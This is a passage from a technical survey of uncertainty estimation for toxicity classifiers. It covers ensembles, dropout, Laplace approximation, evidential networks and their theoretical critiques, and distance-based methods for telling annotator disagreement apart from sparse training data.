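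Bayesian methods start from a posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of every possible setting of the network's weights in light of the training data. In principle, one would draw weights from the posterior and let each draw serve as a member. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so the practical methods approximate it. (Many researchers now regard a deep ensemble as one such approximation, made of a few isolated points.)

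Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing classifier because it needs no extra training or weights, only repeated passes, which can run in parallel. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, so that each pass acts as a member of an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani also showed mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this Bayesian interpretation when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on the training data, since any sensible approximation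 to a posterior has to depend on those data.

The Laplace approximation, which goes back to the 18th century, takes the trained weights θ̂ and places a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution around them:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, Σ), with Σ = [∇²L(θ̂)]⁻¹

Here D is the training data, L is the training loss, and ∇²L is its curvature. If a small change to a weight quickly worsens the fit, the curvature is high and the bell is narrow, so sampled versions of the classifier will hardly differ in that weight. The bell is wide for weights that the data barely constrain. The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a modern network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) recommends applying the method to the last layer only. In the paper's timings, this took almost no longer than a single network, while ensembles and two other methods took two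 to five times as long.

Daxberger and colleagues also tested the last-layer version on five datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data, including Civil Comments. Overall, its probabilities matched the observed frequencies much better than those of an unmodified network and about as well as those of an ensemble. This result concerns the average prediction and doesn't show whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts are right. The last-layer version also misses uncertainty about the earlier layers, because it keeps them fixed. If those layers turn the coded insult into the same numbers as the innocent word, every sampled last layer will give both the same score.

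### How majority labels turn vagueness into disagreement between members

Training on majority votes can make a classifier underestimate aleatoric uncertainty even when data are plentiful. Suppose 70% of the annotator pool would call a message harmful. The majority of three annotators will call it harmful 78% of the time, and the majority of a very large group will almost always do so. A classifier that perfectly learns majority labels from groups of three will therefore output 0.78, which has an entropy of 0.75 bits, while the individual annotators' labels have an entropy of 0.88 bits. With majority labels from very large groups, its output would be close to 1 and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty close to zero.

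Large networks make this worse because they can fit individual labels very closely. If a hundred pieces of satire split the annotators evenly, the majority label will be "harmful" for about fifty and "harmless" for the rest, more or less at random. Ideally, a member would learn to score them all 0.5, but one that memorises the labels becomes nearly certain about each piece. Its score for a new piece then depends on which of the old pieces the new one most resembles in that network's internal representation, which varies with the random starting weights. Two members may score the new piece 0.95 and the other two 0.05.

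Those are the scores from the second row of the table. The formula would give 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty for a message about which the only thing to learn is that people disagree. A team that acted on this estimate would buy more labels, take the majority again, and train another ensemble whose members were individually as confident as before and disagreed with each other just as much.

### Ensemble entropy and annotators' votes

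*Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) tested how well classifiers trained on majority labels can recover the disagreement behind those labels. The researchers used short texts labelled for emotion, film reviews labelled for sentiment, and a balanced set of 4,674 Gab posts labelled as hate speech or not. The emotion and hate speech texts had about three annotators each, and the film reviews had between five and six. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each dataset.

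Each ensemble had five members, trained with different random seeds for 10 to 15 passes through the training data. For every test text, the researchers computed the entropy of the averaged prediction and of the annotators' votes, then correlated the two. They did the same for a single classifier, for Monte Carlo dropout, and for a classifier trained on the full vote shares instead of the majority label.

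| Correlation with the entropy of the votes | Emotion | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Single classifier trained on vote shares | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

On emotion and sentiment, ensembles more than doubled the correlation between predicted entropy and the entropy of the votes, though from a very low base. On hate speech, the ensemble's correlation was 0.07, which means that its entropy accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the entropy of the votes. Training a single classifier on the vote shares instead of the majority labels raised the hate speech correlation about tenfold, so the information in the labels evidently matters more than the number of classifiers.

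Some of the shortfall arises because the entropy of three votes is a noisy target. In the invented dataset from before, where half the texts divide annotators evenly and half get 90% agreement, even a classifier that predicted every label distribution exactly would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with that entropy. Compared with 0.48, a correlation of 0.38 is respectable, but 0.07 is still close to zero.

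Alies and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out disputed texts. They flagged the 40% of texts with the highest ensemble entropy and compared them with the texts on which annotators had disagreed most, which were nearly all the texts without a unanimous vote. The ensembles got 41% of the texts wrong, compared with 44% for a single classifier, 37% for the classifier trained on vote shares, and 51% for random guessing. The methods often flagged different texts. Ensembles, dropout and label smoothing (which trains the classifier to be slightly less sure of every label) each produced a list of the 100 most uncertain film reviews, and only 18 reviews appeared on all three.

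The experiment tests total entropy without separating it into average entropy and mutual information, so it can't show which of the two correlated with the votes. The ensemble's members were the same kind of classifier as the single one, whose entropy barely correlated with the votes. Some of the ensemble's improvement may have come from disagreement between members, which would be epistemic uncertainty under the standard interpretation. But averaging five classifiers also removes some random error, and the published correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

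Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, tested the split on photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by at least ten people. They trained a network on the share of votes each emotion received and used Monte Carlo dropout. Average entropy had a correlation of 0.30 with annotator disagreement, while the correlation for mutual information was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The photographs with the highest mutual information included dark-skinned faces and a face turned away from the camera, even where nearly all the annotators had agreed. The researchers suspect the cause was the pretraining dataset, which consisted largely of white celebrities.

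That is how the split is supposed to work, with disagreement between annotators raising the aleatoric estimate and thin data raising the epistemic one. But a correlation of 0.30 is modest, and the observation about skin colour rests on a handful of extreme examples. The study also had ten or more votes per item and a classifier trained on all of them, and most harm datasets have neither.

### Members that agree and are wrong

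Members can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing on a message they have not learned to interpret. Toxicity classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, which already encodes the ordinary meanings of words. Suppose all four members start from the same model, and its training data contained the coded insult only in its innocent sense. All four may then score the message 0.05, the confident mistake described earlier, which is 3.8 bits away from the label distribution. Because they agree, the mutual information is zero, and the ensemble's output would give no one a reason to collect labels.

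The best evidence that this happens with toxicity data comes from *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), which compared Bayesian methods on six datasets. One was Civil Comments, on which the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on the image classification datasets, but on the two text datasets they were no more accurate and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that the ensemble members start so close together that training leads them all to the same solution.

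Ensembles helped on image tasks where the members also shared a pretrained starting point, so sharing one can't be the whole explanation. Short training is also a poor explanation, because the Civil Comments classifiers were trained for 84,000 updates and one set of image classifiers for 97,000. Both text experiments used DistilBERT, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to that model. They also measured accuracy and calibration, not mutual information. Still, if the members had made very different errors, averaging their predictions should have changed the results.

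The ensembles that Alies and colleagues fine-tuned behaved differently from single classifiers, so fine-tuned members don't always make the same predictions. Varying the length of training may have helped keep their predictions different. But if changing the training schedule can raise or lower the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the estimate depends on more than the amount of training data.

### What Wimmer and colleagues object to

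Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that average entropy and mutual information would be poor measures even if the ensemble members represented the classifier's state of knowledge perfectly. They use second-order distributions, which assign a probability to every possible value of p* and so express how sure the classifier is of its own probability. They list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and check whether mutual information has them.

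One of these properties is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues represent complete ignorance, as Bayesians often do, by treating every probability of harm between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The mutual information for this belief is only 0.28 bits and the average entropy is 0.72 bits, so most of the uncertainty would be classed as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a belief that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, which rules out everything in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

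If four ensemble members score a message 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, their mutual information is only 0.39 bits, even though the scores are spread widely. If two members score it 0.05 and the other two score it 0.95, the mutual information is 0.71 bits.

Mutual information also changes when a belief moves along the scale without getting wider, though Wimmer and colleagues think it should stay the same. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 has 0.039 bits of mutual information, while one spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 has 0.068. A moderation team that sorts messages by mutual information will therefore tend to rank those with scores near 0 or 1 above equally uncertain ones near the middle. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose, because a shift from 0.01 to 0.05 arguably matters more than one from 0.50 to 0.54.

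The paper also claims, mistakenly, that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average. Such a spread leaves the total entropy unchanged and always lowers the average entropy, because entropy is strictly concave, so their difference, the mutual information, must rise. The other objections don't depend on this one.

Their criticism of average entropy is more serious for harm classifiers. The average is taken over the classifier's estimated distribution over p*, so errors in that distribution carry over into the average. When a classifier has no information about p*, the true entropy could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, yet the average is 0.72, which could be mistaken for a measurement. Wimmer and colleagues add that if total and epistemic uncertainty both start at the same maximum before any data arrive, the aleatoric part must start at zero, whatever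 its true value, because the two parts have to sum to the total. They suggest that the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. The images were equally clear at every training size, so the true aleatoric uncertainty stayed constant. Yet in three of the four cases, the average entropy started high and fell as data were added, and mutual information was mostly low even with very little data. In moderation, this would make the coded insult look like a matter of opinion when the classifier had seen too few examples of it.

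Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a related problem when they tested an ensemble on a curve whose noise grew steadily from left to right. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate stayed flat beyond the range of the training data, even though the noise kept growing, because the ensemble had to learn the amount of noise from data and had none there. They still judged ensembles the best overall of the four methods they compared at separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

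Wimmer and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the problem of vagueness. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones using only clear examples, then tested them on near-squares. The increase in uncertainty was mainly aleatoric with the ensemble, as the researchers had expected for borderline shapes, but mainly epistemic with the Laplace approximation. Either result is defensible, since near-squares are borderline cases and were also missing from the training data. A team that used only one method would therefore have no reason to doubt its result, even though the other method, trained on the same images, gave a different one.

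### The reply from subjective risk

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to these objections by proposing measures for each label separately, including the variance split. Using variance resolves one objection, because shifting a belief along the scale doesn't change its variance. The objection about ignorance remains, because conflict still scores higher than ignorance. The variance is 0.08 if every probability of harm is equally plausible (ignorance) and 0.25 if only 0 and 1 are (conflict).

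Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, think the search for measures that satisfy a list of properties is misguided. In their view, a measure of uncertainty follows from two earlier choices, how to penalise errors and what to deploy. They start with the cross-entropy and swap the roles of the classifier and the annotators. Instead of drawing labels from the annotators and penalising the classifier, they draw labels from the classifier and penalise them according to how improbable they are under p*. The average penalty, which they call the expected subjective risk, is

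−Σ p̄(y) log₂ p*(y) = KL(p̄||p*) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ||p̄) + (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The last two terms are the mutual information and the average entropy. The remaining term is a bias, the distance between the average prediction and the label distribution. Replacing the logarithmic penalty with a squared one gives the variance split plus the bias (p̄ − p*)². Entropy and variance can therefore rank messages differently without either being wrong, because they come from different penalties.

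Whether disagreement between members counts as epistemic depends on what the team will deploy. If the team will pick one of the four classifiers, the 0.71 bits in the two-camp example measure its uncertainty about which one it will get. If it will deploy the average, as is usual with ensembles, that uncertainty no longer applies. The same 0.71 bits are then part of the entropy of a single predictor that outputs 0.5, and Alamri and colleagues point out that this entropy would conventionally be called aleatoric.

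This derivation explains where the formulas come from and makes some of the dispute over definitions unnecessary, but it is less help in judging whether the data are sparse. Wimmer and colleagues disputed the claim that mutual information measures ignorance, not the algebra. The derivation tends to support them, because it makes the mutual information term depend on the deployment plan.

The bias term is the larger difficulty. When all four members score the coded insult 0.05, the bias is 3.8 bits and the mutual information is zero. Alamri and colleagues treat the bias as a check against reality, separate from the classifier's uncertainty, but they report that two other groups count it as epistemic and consider current estimates incomplete without it. Under the definition Tomov and colleagues use, epistemic uncertainty is the divergence of the prediction from the label distribution p*, so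 an error shared by every member counts in full. Computing this divergence requires p*, which can't be obtained by training more members on the same data.

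## Evidential networks, which predict a belief about the label probabilities

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution over the probability of harm instead of a single score. One classifier therefore produces the score and estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one pass, without the several classifiers that an ensemble needs.

### Pseudo-counts of evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known version. Their network has one output per label, which can't go below zero and which they call the evidence e for that label. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread belief over sets of probabilities that add up to one:

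αₖ = eₖ + 1

With two labels, the predicted belief is a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) represents no evidence, so every probability of harm from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, each vote adds 1 to the parameter for its label, so 49 votes for "harmful" and 49 for "harmless" turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(50, 50). The network has no votes on a new message, so it has to predict an equivalent number of votes for each label from the text.

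If K is the number of labels and S the sum of the αₖ, everything else follows:

- mean probability: p̄ₖ = αₖ / S
- total evidence: S − K
- vacuity: u = K / S
- expected entropy (estimated aleatoric part): [ψ(S+1) − Σ (αₖ/S) ψ(αₖ+1)] / ln 2
- mutual information (estimated epistemic part): H(p̄) − expected entropy

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. The last two formulas give what the ensemble's formulas would give with infinitely many members drawn from the Beta.

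A network should output something like Beta(50, 50) for satire if it was trained on plenty of evenly disputed examples, and Beta(1, 1) for the coded insult if it was trained on none.

| | Satire: Beta(50, 50) | Coded insult: Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total evidence | 98 | 0 |
| Vacuity | 0.02 | 1 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.99 bits | 0.72 bits |
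| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.01 bits | 0.28 bits |

Vacuity clearly distinguishes the two messages, and so does mutual information if we compare one message with the other. Comparing the aleatoric and epistemic parts within a single message doesn't work because, as Wimmer and colleagues objected, even complete ignorance is measured as mostly aleatoric. No parameter can fall below 1, so 0.28 bits is also the most epistemic uncertainty this network can report for two labels, and the aleatoric part is always larger. A team that called a message a matter of opinion whenever the aleatoric part was larger would therefore call every message a matter of opinion.

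*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) shows the intended behaviour on restaurant reviews. Given the irrelevant sentence "Deep learning is data hungry", an ordinary sentiment classifier gave its label a probability of 99%, while the evidential one output parameters of 1 and 1, meaning no evidence. For a furious review, it output 1 and 99. In a similar example, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 at some angles and a 5 at others, whereas theirs became uncertain.

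### The loss treats disputed texts as unfamiliar ones

For each training item, Sensoy and colleagues minimise

Σₖ [(yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(S + 1)] + λ KL[Dir(α̃) || Dir(1, …, 1)]

where yₖ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the mean. The second is the variance of the belief, which shrinks as evidence grows. The third is a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the belief back towards "I do not know". It applies only to misleading evidence: α̃ is α with the recorded label's parameter reset to 1, so evidence for the right answer costs nothing. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't retreat into ignorance before it has learned anything.

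Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero for any item the network can't classify correctly. That is sensible for a smudged digit, but no network can reliably predict the label on satire that divides annotators evenly. Half of the labels will make its evidence for either side misleading. With λ at 1 and unlimited labels, the formula for this satire is lowest at about Beta(1.1, 1.1), which has a vacuity of 0.89. For an equally familiar kind of message that 95% of annotators call harmful, the minimum is at about Beta(9, 1), with a vacuity of 0.20. If all annotators agree, the evidence grows without limit.

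Real networks may not reach these minima, but training still pushes them in the wrong direction for anyone who wants to tell thin data from a vague concept. The network was trained on as much satire as it could need, yet training rewards it for outputting the vacuity expected if it had been trained on almost none. More labels for the satire would be just as divided, so they would not change the vacuity.

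### One label can't show how much evidence is right

A different regulariser would avoid this fault, but there is a more basic problem with learning a belief about the label distribution p* from labels. An ordinary classifier can learn a probability because each label is a draw from p*. A belief about p* describes the learner's knowledge, which no dataset records. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that each text has one fixed p*, so there is no sample of p*s to check the belief against.

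Suppose the training data hold N labels for one kind of text and a share θ of them are "harmful". If the network outputs the belief Q for that kind of text, its average loss is

θ L(Q, harmful) + (1 − θ) L(Q, harmless)

The best belief does not depend on N, the number of labels. It is the same for two evenly split labels as for two million, although a belief that reflected the evidence would be vague in the first case and almost certain in the second. This holds for any loss that adds up a fixed penalty for each item.

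The amount of evidence the network learns to output depends on the loss. One option scores only the mean, with a penalty of −log₂(αₖ/S) for the recorded label k. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both receive a penalty of exactly 1 bit for either label, so the loss does not favor either one. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that for Dirichlet outputs the best solution under such losses is never unique.

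The other option, which Sensoy and colleagues chose, averages the penalty over the belief, so any spread in the belief increases it. Without the regulariser, the average penalty for an evenly disputed text is 0.667 at Beta(1, 1) and 0.505 at Beta(50, 50), and it approaches 0.5 as the evidence grows. Bengs and colleagues prove that for the usual losses the minimum is a belief concentrated on a single probability, regardless of sample size, so even with only three labels the loss is lowest when the network expresses no uncertainty about p*.

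So the regulariser has to do the work, and Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what it does. They showed that several losses with quite different justifications are the same loss in disguise. When the penalty inside it is logarithmic and the regulariser pulls the whole belief towards Dir(1, …, 1), the network's ideal output is

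Dir(1 + p*/λ)

meaning that each label's parameter is 1 plus its share of the vote divided by λ. The total evidence is always 1/λ, a number the developers chose before training. For the satire, it gives the following.

| Regulariser weight λ | Ideal output | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.80 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

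The text, the annotators and the amount of data are the same in every row. Shen and colleagues conclude that neither estimate matches its definition, because the epistemic estimate doesn't vanish with unlimited data and the aleatoric estimate depends on a setting unrelated to the annotators. The target is also fixed for the squared error, but it has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues' version of that loss also penalises all evidence, whereas the 2018 original doesn't penalise evidence for the recorded label, so the formula above doesn't exactly describe the original network.

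Shen and colleagues also correct the proofs of two further theorems by Bengs and colleagues, one about regularisers that are too strong and one about those that are too weak. Both proofs assume that a belief concentrated on one point has zero entropy, but for a continuous distribution the entropy is minus infinity. After the correction, the theorem about weak regularisers fails, because any positive weight on the regulariser prevents total certainty. The conclusion about strong regularisers holds more broadly than before, because the belief stays spread out at every positive weight, however much data arrives.

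### Could a cleverer loss fix it?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could reward honest reporting of a belief about probabilities. Proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic penalty, reward honest reporting of ordinary probabilities. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can't expect to score better by giving any other number.

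The difficulty with second-order beliefs follows from the definition of the expected score. A learner whose belief is Beta(1, 1) and one whose belief is Beta(50, 50) both assign probability 0.5 to the next label being "harmful". Since the loss depends only on the report and the label, both learners expect the same loss from any given report, so the same reports are best for both. No loss can therefore make each learner strictly prefer to report its true belief. A second label on the same text would distinguish the two beliefs, because two labels agree more often under Beta(1, 1) than under Beta(50, 50).

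The formal theorem makes the stronger claim that, under either of two conditions, an honest report can't minimise the loss, even in a tie with other reports. The two conditions don't cover every possible loss. The first covers losses that depend only on the probability the mean gives to the recorded label, and the theorem is wrong about at least one of these. With two labels, squared error on the mean meets the condition, and an honest report does minimise it. Every other belief with the same mean also minimises it, so this loss still can't be used to learn the amount of evidence.

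Shen and colleagues object that the result has limited scope, since evidential methods can be written as matching the network's belief to a target belief, a form Bengs and colleagues did not analyse. The objection is fair when someone can supply a meaningful target. But the ordinary losses still compare one reported belief with one label, and Shen and colleagues themselves call the target those losses imply artificial.

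### What the trained networks did

Jürgens and colleagues propose comparing an evidential network's belief with a reference distribution, which is built by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording its prediction. The spread of those predictions shows how much the answer depends on the particular training data. The spread also depends on sample size, as the network's belief should. They don't present the reference distribution as the only true measure of epistemic uncertainty, and a classifier with a systematic bias would repeat that bias in every run.

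The researchers simulated yes-or-no labels whose true probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9, trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 of them, and resampled the data 100 times to get a reference distribution for the beliefs. Averaging the penalty without a regulariser produced beliefs concentrated almost at a single point. Adding a regulariser widened them, but at all six strengths tried they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples and scored only the mean, the amount of evidence varied widely with the random starting weights. When they averaged the penalty without a regulariser, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

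Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting an uncertainty budget, a total for all training items that the developers fix through λ. Their theorem about regularised losses is fairly weak on its own, since it shows only that at least one weight gives a wrong belief for at least one input. The formula from Shen and colleagues extends the problem to every weight.

Shen and colleagues trained several evidential methods on increasing amounts of real data. Test accuracy rose as expected, but the average mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. Labelling thousands more examples of the coded insult could therefore correct a harm classifier's score without lowering its epistemic estimate, so the team couldn't use that estimate to tell when to stop labelling.

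Evidential networks apply the penalty once per example, as do the equations in the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues, so the sample size cancels. One of the paper's simulations seems to contradict this. It computed the best belief about a fair coin, and at λ = 0.5 the entropy of that belief fell from 9.2 bits after 10 tosses to 2.7 after 100,000, with a maximum of about 10. But the results depend almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to λ (1,000 tosses at λ = 10 give the same entropy as 100 tosses at λ = 1), which is what we would see if the simulation applied the penalty once for the whole dataset.

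### Why the method can still be useful

Evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors, which train a classifier to produce large raw outputs on familiar data and small ones elsewhere. Total evidence serves the same purpose in evidential networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the methods detected images from outside the set best at the smallest weight tried, 0.0001. Under the formula, that weight trains the network toward 10,000 pseudo-counts for every familiar photograph. Each photograph actually has only one label, so the count is far too high, but it helps distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

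Jürgens and colleagues likewise accept that the estimates can rank inputs even if their size means nothing. A moderation team could use such a ranking to pick the hundred strangest messages of the week, but not to decide that a message has too little evidence behind it in absolute terms, or to compare two classifiers trained with different weights. Even among familiar kinds of text, the ranking doesn't reflect epistemic uncertainty alone, because of how the original loss treats disputed texts. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) reports that in some image models and BERT-type language models the total evidence also helps to distinguish the classes, so it reflects more than ignorance.

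*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the proofs and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It uses an entropy regulariser and stops training early so that the belief doesn't collapse to a point. This is reasonable engineering, but it makes the reported uncertainty depend partly on when training stopped. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended effect of the regulariser. But the regulariser acts on training items, so how far its effect carries to a new slur depends on how the network generalises.

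### Repairs

Some variants address that gap directly. Prior networks train on a second set of deliberately foreign examples and learn to output a flat belief for them. Shen and colleagues found them sensitive to the choice of network design, and a moderation team would have to collect foreign examples that resemble slurs nobody has coined yet. Posterior networks instead tie evidence to data density. They estimate how densely the training examples of each label cluster around the new input and set

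αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × density of label k at this input

where Nₖ is the number of training examples with label k. Far from all the data the density should approach zero, leaving Beta(1, 1), and N is back in the formula. Yet when Shen and colleagues compared two such methods with a plain evidential network on images, they saw no clear advantage. The density estimates may work poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions, and these methods train with one of the losses that turned out to be the same in disguise.

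Shen and colleagues recommend distillation as a fix. A team first trains many ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The network now learns from a collection of probabilities for each text, which is the kind of observation Bengs and colleagues said was missing. In the image experiments, this version was among the best at detecting foreign inputs and flagging its own mistakes, and its epistemic estimate no longer ignored sample size. Training takes more compute, but running the classifier still takes little. However, the network can only be as good as the classifiers it copies. It will reproduce their predictions even if they all treat the coded insult as an innocent word, or if each has memorised a different set of majority votes on satire.

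More recent proposals change the form of the belief or the loss. Yoon and Kim, in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, drop the assumption that the belief is a Dirichlet, which they consider too restrictive for complex situations. A more flexible shape may well fit better, but the 2022 proof about averaged penalties applies to beliefs of any shape. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses possibility theory, which grades how compatible each candidate is with the evidence and doesn't require the grades to add up to one. It reports results competitive with the best existing methods from about ten lines of code. The method still uses a single label per item and a hand-set weight on evidence for the other labels, so the objection about sample size seems to apply here too. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) instead simplifies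 the loss. It finds that scoring only the mean closely approximates the usual evidential loss, and that the ordinary classifier is a special case. This fits the criticism, because a loss that depends almost entirely on the mean can't train the network to predict much about the rest of the belief.

Checking whether a repair worked is also hard. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration: among all inputs that receive the same belief, the share of positive labels should equal that belief's mean. He proves that if a model passes, the spread of its belief gives no further information about the label once we know the mean. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration, and it can catch a model whose scores are off only where its belief is spread out. But it can't check whether the amount of evidence is right. A network that assigned Beta(1, 1) to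 every evenly disputed text would pass, and so would one that assigned Beta(50, 50), because both beliefs have a mean of 0.5 and half of the labels would be "harmful".

Little has been published on evidential networks for toxicity and hate speech. Researchers have applied the underlying theory of evidence to hateful memes, combining separate judgements of the text and the picture and assigning some belief to ignorance, but they evaluated the result by its classification performance. There seems to be no published test of whether an evidential network's aleatoric estimate follows annotators' votes on harmful text, or whether its vacuity falls as it trains on more examples of a new slur.

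## Separate estimators for distance from the data and for disagreement

Ensembles and evidential networks estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the same predictions, so whatever distorts the predictions tends to distort both estimates. Other researchers build a separate estimator for each kind. To detect sparse training data, they measure how far a new message lies from the training examples, regardless of the label the classifier gives it. To estimate disagreement, they train an extra output on annotators' votes. Part of the motivation is a proof by Tomov and colleagues that no formula can recover both kinds of uncertainty from a single prediction.

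### Distance from the training examples

Before a neural classifier assigns probabilities, it turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, the text's representation. Similar texts should have similar representations, so a representation far from those of the training texts suggests an unfamiliar message. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Developers run the training texts through the finished network and average the representations for each label c to find its centre, μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely representations spread around their centres in each direction. The score for a new text x with representation h(x) is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

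U_E(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to a distance in directions where the training texts vary little. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A text 0.5 from the centre on the first number would score 0.25, and a text 0.5 from the centre on the second would score 25.

Density models are closely related to distance-based methods. Deep deterministic uncertainty fits a Gaussian to each label's representations, sums the Gaussians weighted by label frequency, and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. Robust density estimation compresses the representations, then fits a separate covariance matrix for each label while limiting the influence of outliers.

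None of these scores uses the annotators' votes on similar texts. The satire from the moderation queue resembles many training examples, so its distance should be small even though annotators are evenly split. The coded insult should be far from the training data if the network represents the new use of the word differently from the innocent one. If it doesn't, the distance is small, and the last-layer Laplace approximation also fails to detect that the message is unfamiliar.

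Distance is also only a rough measure of how much training data lies near a message. A single Gaussian per label covers any gaps between clusters of training texts, so a message in a gap near the centre gets a small distance even though the training data contained nothing like it. Labelling 300 examples of the coded insult would barely move the centre of a label with hundreds of thousands of texts, so their distance would fall mainly if retraining changed the representation.

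### A hybrid of distance and the classifier's own doubt

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combined distance with an aleatoric score. They wanted to choose which predictions a toxicity detector should pass to human moderators. Their aleatoric score is one minus the highest label probability, known as the softmax response. (Entropy gave very similar results.) Distances and probabilities have no common unit, so the algorithm works with ranks in a reference set of texts:

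1. Compute the distance and the softmax response of the new text.
2. If the distance is at or below a threshold, δ_min, treat the text as familiar. If its softmax response is also above a second threshold, δ_max, treat it as ambiguous and use the rank of its softmax response among all reference texts.
3. If the text is familiar but not ambiguous, rank its softmax response among the familiar texts only. There are fewer of these, so the text gets a lower rank.
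4. If the text is not familiar, use a weighted average of its two ranks among all reference texts: (1 − α) × distance rank + α × softmax rank.

The researchers chose the two thresholds and α using a fifth of the training data. Even at the highest δ_min they tried, no more than the nearest fifth of the training texts count as familiar, so most messages get the weighted average.

Suppose there are 1,000 reference texts and α is 0.5. The satire ranks 100th for distance and 990th for softmax response, so it is familiar and ambiguous and scores 990. The coded insult, also with a probability of 0.5, has the same softmax rank but ranks 980th for distance, so it scores 985. Both go to a moderator, as they should, but the combined score doesn't show which of them needs more labels. A team that wants to know has to keep the distance and softmax ranks separate. If the classifier had confidently called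 the insult harmless, its softmax rank might be 200, and the distance would raise its score to 590, which is probably still too low for a moderator to see it.

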